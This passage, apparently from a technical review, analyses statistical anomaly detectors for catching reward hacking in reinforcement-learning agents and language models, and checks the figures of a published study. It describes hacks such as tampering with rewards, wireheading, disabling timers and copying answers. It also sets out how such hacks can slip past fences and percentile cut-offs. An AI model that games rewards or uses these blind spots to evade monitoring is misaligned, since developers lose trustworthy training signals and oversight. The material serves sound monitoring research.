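| Pass rate | Median ± 3 MAD flags | 3-IQR fences flag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Every pass | Every pass |
| 25% to 50% | Every pass | Nothing |
| 50% to 75% | Every failure | Nothing |
| Above 75% | Every failure | Every failure |

Neither rule can separate a hacked pass from an honest one. The median rule can also reverse during training. If an agent honestly improves its pass rate from 45 to 55 percent, the rule stops flagging passes and starts flagging failures.

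Setting a minimum spread keeps the cut-off from collapsing onto the median, but a minimum large enough to stop the false alarms also stops the rule from flagging anything. A more promising fix is to apply the rule to another measure, such as the time taken or the number of actions, which can vary among episodes with the same reward. An agent that reads the answer from a file may pass unusually quickly, but a rule based on time would miss a hack that takes as long as a normal solution.

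A maximum score causes a related problem even when rewards vary smoothly. If scores can't exceed 1 and the honest quartiles are 0.5 and 0.8, the 3-IQR fence is at 1.7, which no hack can reach. The rules can also fail when rewards fall into two groups. In the earlier example of a hack midway between 100 failures and 100 successes, the hack's return is the median, so a rule based on distance from the median would give it the lowest anomaly score of any episode.

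### Skewed rewards

Honest returns often have a long tail on the high side. Consider a game that pays a point per second until the agent crashes, with the same small chance of a crash in every second. The returns then follow an exponential distribution almost exactly: most attempts are short and a few last a long time. Every rule flags far more honest episodes than it would on normal data:

| Rule | Normal returns | Exponential returns |
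|---|---|---|
| 3 MAD, unscaled | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| 3 MAD, scaled | 0.27% | 5.9% |
| 1.5 IQR | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 IQR | 0.0002% | 0.9% |

The flagged episodes are simply the best runs.

The adjusted boxplot, which Hubert and Vandervieren introduced in 2008, moves the fences to allow for skewness. It measures skewness with the medcouple, or MC. To calculate it, a program takes every pair made up of one value below the median and one above. For each pair, it subtracts the lower value's distance from the median from the upper value's distance, and divides the result by the sum of the two distances. The medcouple is the median of these ratios. It is 0 for symmetric data and 1/3 for the exponential distribution. For data with a long upper tail, the fences are

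Q1 − 1.5 × e^(−4MC) × IQR and Q3 + 1.5 × e^(3MC) × IQR.

For exponential returns, this adjustment reduces false alarms from 4.8 percent to about 0.3 percent, but it also lets larger hacks go undetected. If the average game lasts 100 seconds, the upper fence rises from 303 points to 587. The adjusted fence would then miss a hack worth 500 points, which even the 3-IQR fence, at 468, would catch.

Hacks can also create skewness that raises the adjusted fence above them. If hacks that return 26 each replace the two highest of the ten returns, the 3-IQR fence stays at 24 and flags both. The honest returns by themselves are close to symmetric, but the hacks raise the medcouple to 0.48. This moves the adjusted fence to about 34, so it misses both hacks. The medcouple's breakdown point is only 25 percent, so the adjustment doesn't help once hacks are common.

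Taking logarithms is a simpler remedy when all returns are positive. Iglewicz and Hoaglin point out that lognormal data, whose logarithms are normal, will typically seem to contain outliers if an analyst assumes that the data are normal. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the 3-IQR rule flags about 3.3 percent of honest returns before the transformation and 2 in a million after it. The transformation again reduces sensitivity, since a hack would have to earn more than 100 times the median return to be flagged.

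### When an extreme reward is evidence of error

A fence can show that a reward is extreme, but an extreme reward might come from extremely good work. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when it does. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of the episode and X is the error in the reward. It then examines how the average of V among episodes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

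The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues proved that, under a slightly stronger condition, the average true value among the selected episodes falls back to the average over all episodes. The proof assumes that the true value V and the error X are independent, that V has a finite mean and that V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's. When the sum of V and X is enormous, the most likely explanation is an enormous error and an ordinary true value.

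Light-tailed errors give the opposite result. Suppose the true value V is independent of the error X and has a finite mean but no upper limit. If P(X > x + 1) / P(X > x) tends to zero as x grows, then the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Suppose the true value V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error X has the same distribution, episodes with a proxy reward above 10 have an average true value of about 5, and those above 20 average about 10, so about half of an extreme reward is true value. If instead X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, the averages are about 0.31 and 0.15, and almost all of an extreme reward is error. Exponentially distributed errors fall between these cases. With a mean error of 1, the average true value levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

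A flag on an extreme reward is good evidence of error only when errors are heavy-tailed. Even then, it doesn't show that the agent did worse than usual, because the average true value at extreme rewards returns to its usual level but doesn't fall below it.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. In their example, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value V, but it occurs only when V is between −1 and 1. Extreme proxy rewards then come from mediocre episodes with large errors. (They give the limiting average of V as 0. It should be 1, the top of that range, but their conclusion still holds because the average doesn't keep growing.) Dependence can also make extreme rewards a bad sign. The kernel that returned a copied answer and disabled the timing had a huge error because it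 did none of the computation.

The assumption about the tail of V can also fail. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a very large profit may well be real.

They also tested two reward models, which are neural networks trained to score text as a person would. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and used the second to score 16,000 responses from a chat model too. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the second model on random text. This suggests that the errors are also light-tailed, in which case an extreme score from such a model wouldn't by itself be strong evidence of error. But neither kind of sample came from an agent trained to exploit the reward model. Rewards based on a timer or a game score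 may behave quite differently, since one bug can produce an almost unlimited value.

Heavy-tailed errors also make rare, extreme hacks more likely, and fences catch these best. Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty, by getting enormous rewards slightly more often. One episode in 1,000 with a return of 10,000 adds about 10 to the average, and any of the rules above would flag it if the other returns were ordinary. Capping the reward prevents this, but an agent then has to hack more often to gain as much. If honest episodes average 13 and no return can exceed 20, hacks must make up at least 71 percent of episodes to raise the average by 5, which is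 too many for either the quartile fence or the median rule to flag.

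## How the contamination rate and the base rate decide the alarms

The quartile and median rules come with a cut-off, but an isolation forest only ranks episodes from most to least unusual, so the user has to decide how far down the ranking to raise alarms. In most software, the user does this by setting a contamination rate, the share of episodes to treat as anomalous.

### What the setting changes

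According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* uses the contamination rate to set the threshold on the scores. With the same random seed, rates of 0.1 and 0.01 produce the same trees, scores and ranking, but the program flags the top 10 percent of the reference set at 0.1 and the top 1 percent at 0.01. LinkedIn's *isolation forest* (2019) works the same way. Because the setting doesn't affect the ranking, changing it can't improve the AUC.

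The default contamination rate varies by library. PyOD's *API CheatSheet* gives a default of 0.1 for its anomaly detectors, so a user who keeps it gets 1,000 flags in 10,000 reference episodes, even if every episode is honest. scikit-learn also used 0.1 until version 0.22, when it switched to an automatic option. LinkedIn's default is 0, which flags no episodes.

The automatic option flags every episode with an anomaly score above 0.5, without estimating how many outliers there are. An episode scores 0.5 when its mean path equals c(n). The documentation gives the cut-off as −0.5 because the program stores scores with the sign reversed. Under the formula of Zheng and colleagues, about a third of 256 evenly spaced honest values have paths shorter than c(n), so the automatic option could flag about a third of a batch that contains no hacks.

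*ASTRA* (2026), which describes an automated system for astronomy, gives an example of a fixed contamination rate producing misleading flags. An isolation forest flagged 150 galaxies in a sample to which the researchers had added artificial anomalies, but the flags didn't pick out the added groups. When the researchers replaced the fixed rate with a threshold that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are mistaken, the detector flagged nothing. They concluded that the added groups weren't outliers on the five features in use, and that the original detector had been "reporting its own parameter rather than the data". In a blind test with anomalies that did lie apart from the rest, the new threshold recovered the right share of anomalies. Both versions would miss a reward hack with ordinary features, but the second wouldn't produce 150 false leads.

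### Two ceilings

If a detector flags a share g of N episodes, and a share p of the episodes are hacks, then the number of flagged hacks can't exceed the number of flags, gN, or the number of hacks, pN. Recall is the number of flagged hacks divided by pN, so it is at most g/p. Precision is the same number divided by gN, so it is at most p/g.

Akter and colleagues set the contamination rate to 0.1, and experts judged 21.3 percent of their annotated episodes to be hacks. At that base rate, a detector that flags a tenth of the episodes has a recall of at most 0.10/0.213, or 47 percent, even if it ranks every hack above every honest episode. If only 2 percent of episodes are hacks, the same detector has a precision of at most 0.02/0.10, or 20 percent, so at least four in five flags are false alarms.

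Precision and recall can both reach 1 only when g, the share of episodes flagged in the batch under review, equals the base rate p. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is at most 2 × min(g, p)/(g + p). When g is 10 percent, this limit is 0.64 at a base rate of 21.3 percent and 0.33 at 2 percent. g may differ from the contamination rate if the user set the cut-off on other episodes.

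### Precision at different base rates

Real detectors also rank some honest episodes above hacks. Let r be the recall and f the false positive rate. Flagged hacks then make up a share pr of all episodes, and flagged honest episodes make up (1 − p)f, so

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

| Recall | False positive rate | Precision, 20% hacks | Precision, 2% hacks | Precision, 0.2% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
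| 60% | 10% | 60% | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 15.5% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 1% | 94% | 55% | 10.7% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 99% | 92% | 55% |

The top row uses the recall and false positive rate of the detector in the earlier 100-episode example. Among 10,000 episodes, it raises 800 false alarms when 20 percent are hacks, 980 when 2 percent are, and 998 when 0.2 percent are. The hacks it catches fall from 1,200 to 120 to 12. At the 0.7 percent rate METR found on its HCAST tasks, about one in 25 flagged episodes would be a hack.

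Suppose a detector has 60 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate, and the base rate is 2 percent. Raising recall to 90 percent improves precision by less than 5 percentage points, while cutting the false positive rate to 1 percent improves it by 44. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer security, using the example of a small network that writes a million log records a day, with two break-ins that leave ten records each. Even if the detector catches every break-in, it needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are real, "by which time no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". Axelsson's figures are assumptions he considered plausible, but the arithmetic holds for any detector of rare events.

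### Where to put the cut-off

If a reviewer has checked the reference episodes and found them honest, the cut-off can go at the 90th percentile of their scores. If honest behaviour doesn't change, about 10 percent of later honest episodes will exceed the cut-off, and any hacks the detector catches will add to those alarms. The percentile should come from honest episodes that weren't used to build the trees, because a forest gives higher scores to extreme episodes it was built from than to new ones.

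The result is less predictable if nobody has checked the reference set for hacks. If 5 percent of its episodes are hacks and they all score above the honest ones, the top tenth contains every hack and 5.3 percent of the honest episodes. If 20 percent are hacks, the top tenth contains only half of them, and a cut-off placed there will miss about half of similar hacks in later batches. Some methods use the highest score in the reference data as the cut-off, and *DQS* (2025) warns that undetected anomalies in that data can make the cut-off too high.

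Another approach is to convert each score to a p-value, the probability that an honest episode would score at least as high. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for example, counts language-model responses with a p-value below 0.01 as outliers. If the assumed distribution of honest scores is right, this threshold gives a false positive rate of 1 percent, or about 100 false alarms in 10,000 honest episodes.

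Controlling the false discovery rate is stricter. The user chooses q, the share of flags that may be mistaken. The standard procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most qk/N, and flags the first k episodes. When hacks are rare, the procedure flags them only if their p-values are very small. With 1,000 honest reference episodes, simple counting cannot give a p-value below 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If 50 hacks among 10,000 new episodes outscored the whole reference set, the procedure with q = 0.10 would need p-values of about 0.0005 to flag them, so it would flag none.

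A running percentile recalculates the cut-off from recent scores as training goes on. It adapts when honest behaviour changes, but it can't separate that change from a rise in hacking. The next table shows the share of episodes that each method flags once hacking has settled at a given level, assuming that every hack outranks every honest episode:

| Cut-off | No hacks | 5% hacks | 30% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
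| 90th percentile, honest reference set | 10% | 14.5% | 37% |
| 90th percentile, reference set with 5% hacks | 5.3% | 10% | 34% |
| p-value below 0.01 | 1% | 6% | 31% |
| Running 90th percentile | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A running 90th-percentile rule flags about a tenth of recent scores, whether or not any of them are hacks. Every flag is therefore a false alarm when there are no hacks, and the rule misses two thirds of the hacks when they make up 30 percent of scores. The number of flags rises for a while after hacking starts, because the older scores in the window keep the cut-off low. If hacking jumps from zero to 30 percent and the window covers 50 checkpoints (saved stages of training), hacks fill the top tenth of the window after about 17 checkpoints. From then on, the cut-off lies among the hacks' own scores.

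Akter and colleagues flagged language-model outputs that scored above a running 90th percentile, and reported a precision of 72.8 percent and a recall of 72.4 percent. They present this rule as a way to start in a new domain without calibration data. But about 17.1 percent of the outputs exploited the evaluator, so if the rule had flagged only the expected tenth of outputs, its recall could have been at most 58 percent. The reported figures imply that it flagged about 17 percent. Rising scores during training might explain the extra flags, but then the result is poor evidence of how the rule would perform once scores levelled off.

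The same study starts countermeasures when the detector flags more than 10 percent of a batch. This rule can make sense with a fixed threshold, but if the threshold is a running 90th percentile and scores are steady, about four in ten batches of 100 honest outputs would trigger the countermeasures.

A small labelled sample lets the user pick the cut-off with the best F1. *DQS* points out that many papers on unsupervised detection do this, which technically makes their methods supervised. The sample has to resemble later episodes in its kinds of hacks and its base rate. If half the sampled episodes are hacks but only 2 percent of later ones are, the chosen cut-off tends to be too loose. A random sample has the right base rate but few hacks. At 2 percent, 200 random episodes contain about four hacks, and if the detector catches three of them, a 95 percent confidence interval for its recall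 runs from 19 to 99 percent.

### Estimating the contamination rate without labels

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, try to infer the contamination rate from the data. Their method has four steps:

1. Ten detectors, including an isolation forest, score every example, which turns each example into a point with ten coordinates.
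2. A program describes these points as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and works out how many clusters it needs.
3. It ranks the clusters, putting those with high scores and little spread at the top, and calculates the probability that only the top cluster is anomalous, that the top two are, and so on.
4. It combines these probabilities with the sizes of the clusters to get a probability distribution for the contamination rate.

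On 22 datasets, the mean of that distribution differed from the true rate by 0.026 on average. The next two best of the 21 other methods had errors of 0.033 and 0.036. Using the estimate instead of the true rate lowered detectors' F1 by about 12 percent on average, against 13 percent for the runner-up, but the losses varied between datasets by much more than the gap between the two methods. None of the datasets concerned reward hacking. An error of 2.6 percentage points matters little if 20 percent of episodes are hacks, but it is larger than the base rate if only 2 percent are. With a base rate of 2 percent, setting the contamination rate to 4.6 percent limits precision to about 43 percent.

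The assumptions are a bigger problem for reward hacking. The method assumes that each cluster is entirely normal or entirely anomalous, and it caps the contamination rate at 25 percent. The user supplies the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that anomalies make up more than 15 percent of the data, both 1 percent by default. The program then chooses its remaining parameters so that the final distribution matches both probabilities. With the defaults, it therefore assigns a 99 percent probability of containing anomalies even to a batch of entirely honest episodes.

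Widespread hacking can produce the opposite error. If copies of one hack form the most anomalous cluster and make up 30 percent of the episodes, no choice of parameters fits the user's second number. The program repeats the clustering up to 100 times and, if it still finds no fit, sets the contamination rate to zero.

Later methods make other assumptions. *Blind Localization and Clustering of Anomalies in Textures* (2024), on finding defects in images, sorts the images into clusters and takes the size of the cluster with the lowest average anomaly score as the normal share. On the earlier task with 100 honest failures and 100 honest successes, this method could easily label half of the honest episodes anomalous. *Rethinking Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Multiple Thresholding* (2024) learns separate thresholds for clear inliers and clear outliers, but its rule for inliers uses a number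 of standard deviations that is, by the paper's own account, hard to choose without labels.

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, remove suspected anomalies from the training data without knowing how many there are. They report an average F1 gain of 11.2 percent across eight models and ten datasets. This is encouraging for moderate contamination, but research in this area has mostly been limited to moderate levels. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) gives the usual test range as 0 to 20 percent.

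The base rate is easier to estimate with labelled examples of both kinds. The flagged share is g = pr + (1 − p)f, so a user who knows the recall and the false positive rate can solve for the base rate:

p = (g − f)/(r − f).

If the detector flags 60 percent of labelled hacks (r), 10 percent of honest episodes (f) and 11 percent of new episodes, the estimated share of hacks among the new episodes is (0.11 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 2 percent. With 1,000 new episodes, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the estimate barely distinguishes rare hacking from none. The formula also assumes that new hacks are as easy to detect as the labelled ones. According to *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024), without examples of the contaminating kind, the problem reduces to testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. For reward hacking,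 such a test could show that a batch differs from the reference set, but not that hacking caused the difference.

### Setting the cut-off by capacity and cost

A user who can't estimate the base rate can set the cut-off by how many episodes reviewers have time to read. If one person can read 50 episodes a day and training produces 10,000, the sensible cut-off is the score of the 50th most anomalous episode. The contamination rate is then 0.5 percent, which reflects the reviewer's capacity and is not an estimate of how many episodes are hacks. The ceilings still apply, so if 200 of the 10,000 are hacks, the reviewer can find at most a quarter of them. Using some of the reviewer's time to read random unflagged episodes would give some idea of what the detector misses.

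If there is money or time to read more episodes, an episode is worth reading when the probability that it is a hack, multiplied by the cost of missing a hack, exceeds the cost of reading it. The next table uses the detector with a recall of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent on 10,000 episodes, 200 of them hacks. The distribution of hacks within the ranking is invented, and reading one episode costs 1.

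| Episodes read, from the top | Hacks caught | Total cost if a missed hack costs 20 | Total cost if a missed hack costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 2,900 | 14,100 |
| 400 | 96 | 2,480 | 10,800 |
| 1,100 | 120 | 2,700 | 9,100 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If missing a hack is 20 times as bad as having to read one episode, reading is worthwhile only where at least one episode in 20 is a hack. Of the options in the table, stopping after the top 400 episodes then gives the lowest total loss. The next 700 contain only 24 hacks, or 3.4 percent, although the precision across all 1,100 is 10.9 percent. The decision depends on the precision among the episodes just above the cut-off, which is lower than the average over all flags. If missing a hack is 100 times as bad, those 700 are worth reading too.

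This calculation needs the probability that an episode is a hack, and an anomaly score doesn't provide it. PyOD has a function that returns a "probability" of being an outlier, but by default it only rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The most unusual reference episode gets a 1 even if every episode is honest. A user could estimate the probability by labelling a few dozen episodes from each part of the ranking.

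The harm from a false alarm also changes when a flag triggers an automatic penalty instead of a review, because cancelling the reward of an honest episode teaches the agent to avoid good work. If a is the harm from that mistake and b is the harm from missing a hack, cancelling is worthwhile only when the probability of a hack exceeds a/(a + b). If the two harms are equal, more than half of the episodes near the cut-off would have to be hacks. In the table, that is true at most within the top 100. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) describes detectors with two thresholds that make no decision about cases in between. For reward hacking, the software could cancel rewards above the upper threshold and send the episodes between the two to a reviewer.

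## The direct test on annotated reinforcement-learning episodes

The earlier comparisons used datasets unrelated to reward hacking, but a study from Iowa State University tested both kinds of detector on reinforcement-learning episodes that experts had labelled. Shihab and colleagues released it in 2025, and the same three researchers published a revised version in July 2026, as Akter and colleagues, with the same detectors and results. They report that the isolation forest catches about 75 percent of the hacks it is meant to detect and the quartile rule about 80 percent, and that more than 70 percent of each detector's flags are correct. But their figures conflict with one another, and the isolation forest was probably much less precise on these episodes than they report.

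### The episodes and their labels

The episodes come from 15 environments: five Atari games, four robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, three grid navigation tasks, and three environments built to elicit hacking, called Proxy Trap, Tampering Test and Alignment Challenge. Shihab and colleagues ran five training algorithms (PPO, SAC, DQN, A3C and Rainbow) in each environment with ten random seeds, for a total of 750 training runs. They collected 15,247 episodes, or about 20 per run. Since they report that hacking mostly emerged between episodes 200 and 800, those 20 must be a sample from much longer runs. They don't say how they chose the sample, but the choice affects the base rate, because episodes from the start of training would contain few hacks.

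A panel of three researchers and two practitioners agreed on a true objective for each environment, such as completing the game in Atari or using energy efficiently in MuJoCo. Three experts then labelled 2,156 episodes, with an overall kappa of 0.847, and judged about 459 of them (21.3 percent) to be hacks. Hacks made up 28.7 percent of episodes in the Atari games and 16.2 percent in the robot tasks.

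Nobody labelled the other 13,091 episodes. To study broad patterns, Shihab and colleagues counted one of these as a hack if at least three of their six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and calculate accuracy only from the expert labels. In 18.3 percent of the unlabelled episodes, only one or two detectors raised a flag, so the rule counted those episodes as honest. Akter and colleagues later read 50 of them and dismissed only 24 percent as noise. The rest seemed to be mixtures of several kinds of hack or kinds that the study had no category for, such as losing early on purpose to mislead an opponent. If those 50 are typical, the rule missed hacks in about 14 percent of the unlabelled episodes, which is about 1,820 episodes, or 12 percent of the whole collection. Adding them to the 23.7 percent that the study reports would give a hacking rate of nearly 36 percent,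 far above the experts' figure.

### Six detectors, two of them statistical

Each detector is meant for one kind of hack:

| Kind of hack | Share of hacks | What the detector looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming: meeting the letter of the reward but not its purpose | 39.8% | An unusual ratio of proxy reward to true reward |
| Proxy optimisation: raising a measure that tracks the true objective poorly | 31.2% | A fall in the correlation between proxy and true reward |
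| Objective misalignment: drifting away from the intended behaviour | 18.7% | An improbable sequence of actions |
| Reward tampering: interfering with the reward mechanism | 10.3% together with the next two | Unusual reward statistics |
| Exploitation patterns: using bugs in the environment | | Extreme scores |
| Wireheading: altering its own reward processing or perception | | Changes to the reward code, found with checksums and traces of system calls |

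The tampering detector is the isolation forest, applied to the reward statistics described earlier. Its contamination rate of 0.1 and its cut-off at the 90th percentile of the training scores should be equivalent. Its inputs include neither the agent's actions nor the true reward. It could plausibly catch an agent that overwrites its reward with a huge number, but an agent that adds a small amount at every step would change only the mean, and perhaps not by much.

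The exploit detector applies the 3-MAD bounds and the 3-IQR fences to each episode's score. It needs a typical range of scores for each environment, because the normal range in Breakout can't be used to judge a walking robot's score.

Unlike the other detectors, those for specification gaming and proxy optimisation need the true reward of every episode. Someone who has that reward can check directly whether the proxy has diverged from it, and may have no use for an anomaly detector. Shihab and colleagues list the need for well-defined true objectives as a limitation. This limitation is serious for their main result because these two detectors cover 71 percent of the hacks.

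An ensemble combines all six detectors in a vote weighted by each detector's confidence and past accuracy. In the revised abstract, Akter and colleagues credit the ensemble's results to an "Evaluator Stress Test", which alters superficial features of an output and measures how much its score changes. The description of the six detectors doesn't mention this test, so those results are evidence about the ensemble.

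### Reported accuracy

For the main test, Shihab and colleagues held out whole combinations of environment and algorithm. The isolation forest had a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.748 on reward tampering. Its AUC of 0.763 was the lowest of the six detectors. The exploit rule had a precision of 0.751, a recall of 0.798 and the second-lowest AUC, 0.785. The specification gaming detector, which uses the true reward, scored highest on all three measures.

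The study also ran an isolation forest by itself as a detector of every kind of hack. The next table compares it with the ensemble and five other methods:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of six detectors | 0.784 | 0.817 | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| Difference from a model of expert behaviour | 0.698 | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.724 | 0.671 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
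| Isolation forest | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.672 | 0.689 |
| One-class SVM | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.653 | 0.671 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.600 | 0.634 |
| Ratio threshold | 0.423 | 0.651 | 0.514 | 0.537 |

The LSTM autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal episodes and flags those it reconstructs badly. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal episodes. The random forest is an ordinary classifier trained on the experts' labels, yet it surprisingly did worse than the isolation forest, which learns without labels. Perhaps what the random forest learned didn't generalize to the held-out combinations. The isolation forest's results also depended partly on the labels, because Shihab and colleagues tuned the settings of all these comparison methods on the annotated episodes, which a user without labels couldn't do.

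The ensemble's F1 is 0.128 higher than the isolation forest's, but much of that lead may come from the true reward. When Shihab and colleagues removed the specification-gaming detector, F1 fell from 0.800 to 0.758, and without the proxy-optimisation detector it fell to 0.759. Removing the isolation forest lowered F1 only to 0.792, and removing the exploit rule lowered it to 0.789. Both losses are smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.02. Without the isolation forest, the ensemble missed about 4 more of the 459 hacks. Tampering was so rare that even a perfect tampering detector could have added little, so this small loss doesn't show that the isolation forest detected tampering poorly.

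The isolation forest's contamination rate seems to matter more than whether the forest is included at all. Varying the rate between 0.05 and 0.15 changed F1 by up to 0.04. If that figure refers to the ensemble, a poor contamination rate could lower F1 by five times as much as leaving the isolation forest out. Akter and colleagues also tested the running 90th-percentile cut-off, but only on language-model outputs, using a score for how much a judge's rating depends on formatting. F1 was 0.726 with the running cut-off and 0.734 with a fixed threshold. Neither version applies a running cut-off to the isolation forest.

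Shihab and colleagues tested the ensemble in two further experiments, one with 600 runs in custom environments with different reward functions and the other with a simulated recommender system, a competitive game and a robot. Precision was 0.771 and recall 0.834 in the first experiment, compared with 0.798 and 0.801 in the second. They don't break these results down by detector, so we can't tell how well the isolation forest or the exploit rule did on its own.

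### What the detectors got wrong

Akter and colleagues read 50 false alarms and 50 missed hacks from the annotated episodes. Among the false alarms, 21 were honest exploration, mostly early in training, when agents try many things. One agent controlling HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, started moving backwards, and the detector for improbable actions flagged it. This exploration eventually led to a gait that used 12 percent less energy. Another 14 false alarms came from environments with noisy rewards, where ordinary variation set off the isolation forest, as one would expect given that its features include the variance and the number of sudden jumps. In nine cases the agent was just performing badly.

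Among the missed hacks, 19 were subtle specification gaming, in which the proxy reward and the true reward diverged too little to reach the threshold. Akter and colleagues give the example of an agent in the simulated recommender system that gradually moved towards clickbait. Its divergence score was 0.24, below the threshold of 0.30. Another 13 were exploits of bugs that didn't fit any of the study's categories, and 11 involved slow drift, which detectors that look for abrupt changes tend to miss.

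The 13 new exploits are a disappointing result for anomaly detection, whose main attraction is that it can find hacks nobody has described in advance. Two of the six detectors were meant to do this by flagging unusual rewards and extreme scores.

Some labels are also open to dispute. Akter and colleagues give as an example of a correct detection a Breakout agent that tunneled through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce above it. They say this kept earning points but made no progress on completing the level. In the standard game, however, a player earns points only by breaking bricks, and breaking all of them clears the level, so the agent was playing well unless the environment was unusual.

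### New environments and well-known hacks

Akter and colleagues trained the detectors on one group of environments and tested them on another without adjustment. F1 dropped from about 0.8 to between 0.64 and 0.72. It was lowest when the detectors were trained on robots and tested on Atari games, at 0.64 instead of 0.82.

The exploit rule lost the most, 22 percent, while the detectors that use the true reward lost 8 to 12 percent. Akter and colleagues attribute the rule's loss to its dependence on score ranges and bugs specific to one environment. A user could recalculate the quartiles from unlabeled episodes in the new environment. But those episodes may already include hacks, and once a quarter of them do, the upper fence is no longer reliable.

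Akter and colleagues also ran the detectors on three famous cases. They recreated the circling boat in CoastRunners, and the specification-gaming detector flagged it with a confidence of 0.89. In Tetris, an agent paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing, and the detector for improbable actions flagged it with a confidence of 0.91. In OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents exploited faults in the physics, and the exploit rule found four of the five documented types of exploit.

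Of the three games, only hide-and-seek tested one of the two statistical detectors. That detector's success is hard to interpret because the exploits involved impossible positions and speeds, while the rule as described looks only at scores. The boat-racing game shows even less about anomaly detection, since the detector that caught the hack could compare points with progress in the race. Akter and colleagues report no false positive rate for any of the games, and a detector that flagged every episode would also have caught all the hacks.

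### Checking the numbers

The checks below are arithmetic on the published figures, and neither version of the study contains them.

Specification gaming, proxy optimisation and objective misalignment make up 89.7 percent of the hacks. Tampering, exploits and wireheading make up the other 10.3 percent, which is about 47 episodes, or 2.2 percent of all those annotated. A detector that flags a tenth of the 2,156 episodes flags about 216. Even if all 47 were tampering and the isolation forest caught every one, its precision would be only 22 percent, compared with the reported 72.1 percent.

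The cut-off comes from the training data, so the isolation forest could flag less than 10 percent of the test episodes. But to match the reported precision and recall, it could have raised at most about 49 flags, or 2.3 percent of the episodes, and at most 14 of those could be false alarms. Yet the error review found 14 false alarms from the isolation forest in a sample that covered only about half of the ensemble's mistaken flags. Counting every kind of hack as a success for the isolation forest would make a precision of 72 percent possible, but recall could then be no higher than the 47 percent worked out earlier, and the study reports 74.8 percent.

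The stated uncertainty is also too small. Akter and colleagues report plus or minus 3.8 percentage points for recall, but with at most 47 tampering episodes, chance alone would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus 12 points.

The exploit rule fails a different check, because its reported AUC is too low for its precision and recall. If exploits are at most 2.2 percent of episodes, a precision of 0.751 and a recall of 0.798 mean that the rule flags at most about 0.6 percent of the other episodes. If the flags and the AUC come from the same scores, every flagged exploit ranks above every unflagged episode, so the AUC must be at least 0.798 × 0.994, or 0.793. The reported AUC is 0.785. The figures for specification gaming, objective misalignment and wireheading are inconsistent in the same way.

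The figures reported for the isolation forest that looked for every kind of hack are possible but very unlikely. If 21.3 percent of the test episodes were hacks, a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 0.645 imply a false positive rate of 7.4 percent. Among pairs of one hack and one honest episode, as in the example with 100 episodes, the hack is above the cut-off and the honest episode below it in 59.7 percent, the reverse is true in 2.6 percent, and both are on the same side in the other 37.7 percent. To get an AUC of 0.689, the hack would have to rank higher in only about a quarter of the same-side pairs. The isolation forest would have to be good at separating hacks from honest episodes at the cut-off but much worse than chance at ranking pairs on the same side of it.

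If half of the test episodes were hacks, the figures would be consistent. The false positive rate would be 27.5 percent, and the hack would have to rank higher in 51 percent of the pairs on the same side of the cut-off, which is about what guessing would give. If the ranking within those pairs is random, the share of hacks that best fits the reported figures is 39 percent for the ratio threshold and between 46 and 50 percent for every other method in the table, all far from 21.3 percent.

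A test set with equal numbers of hacks and honest episodes can be a sensible way to compare methods, but Shihab and colleagues don't mention using one. If they did, the isolation forest's precision would be much lower on the episodes as they actually occurred:

| | Half hacks | 21.3% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| False positive rate | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Precision | 70% | 39% |
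| F1 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Among the 2,156 annotated episodes, it would flag about 296 hacks and 467 honest episodes. The ensemble's precision would fall too, from 78 to about 50 percent. The isolation forest's F1 of 0.672 would be barely better than that of flagging every episode, which on a test set that is half hacks gives a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.667.

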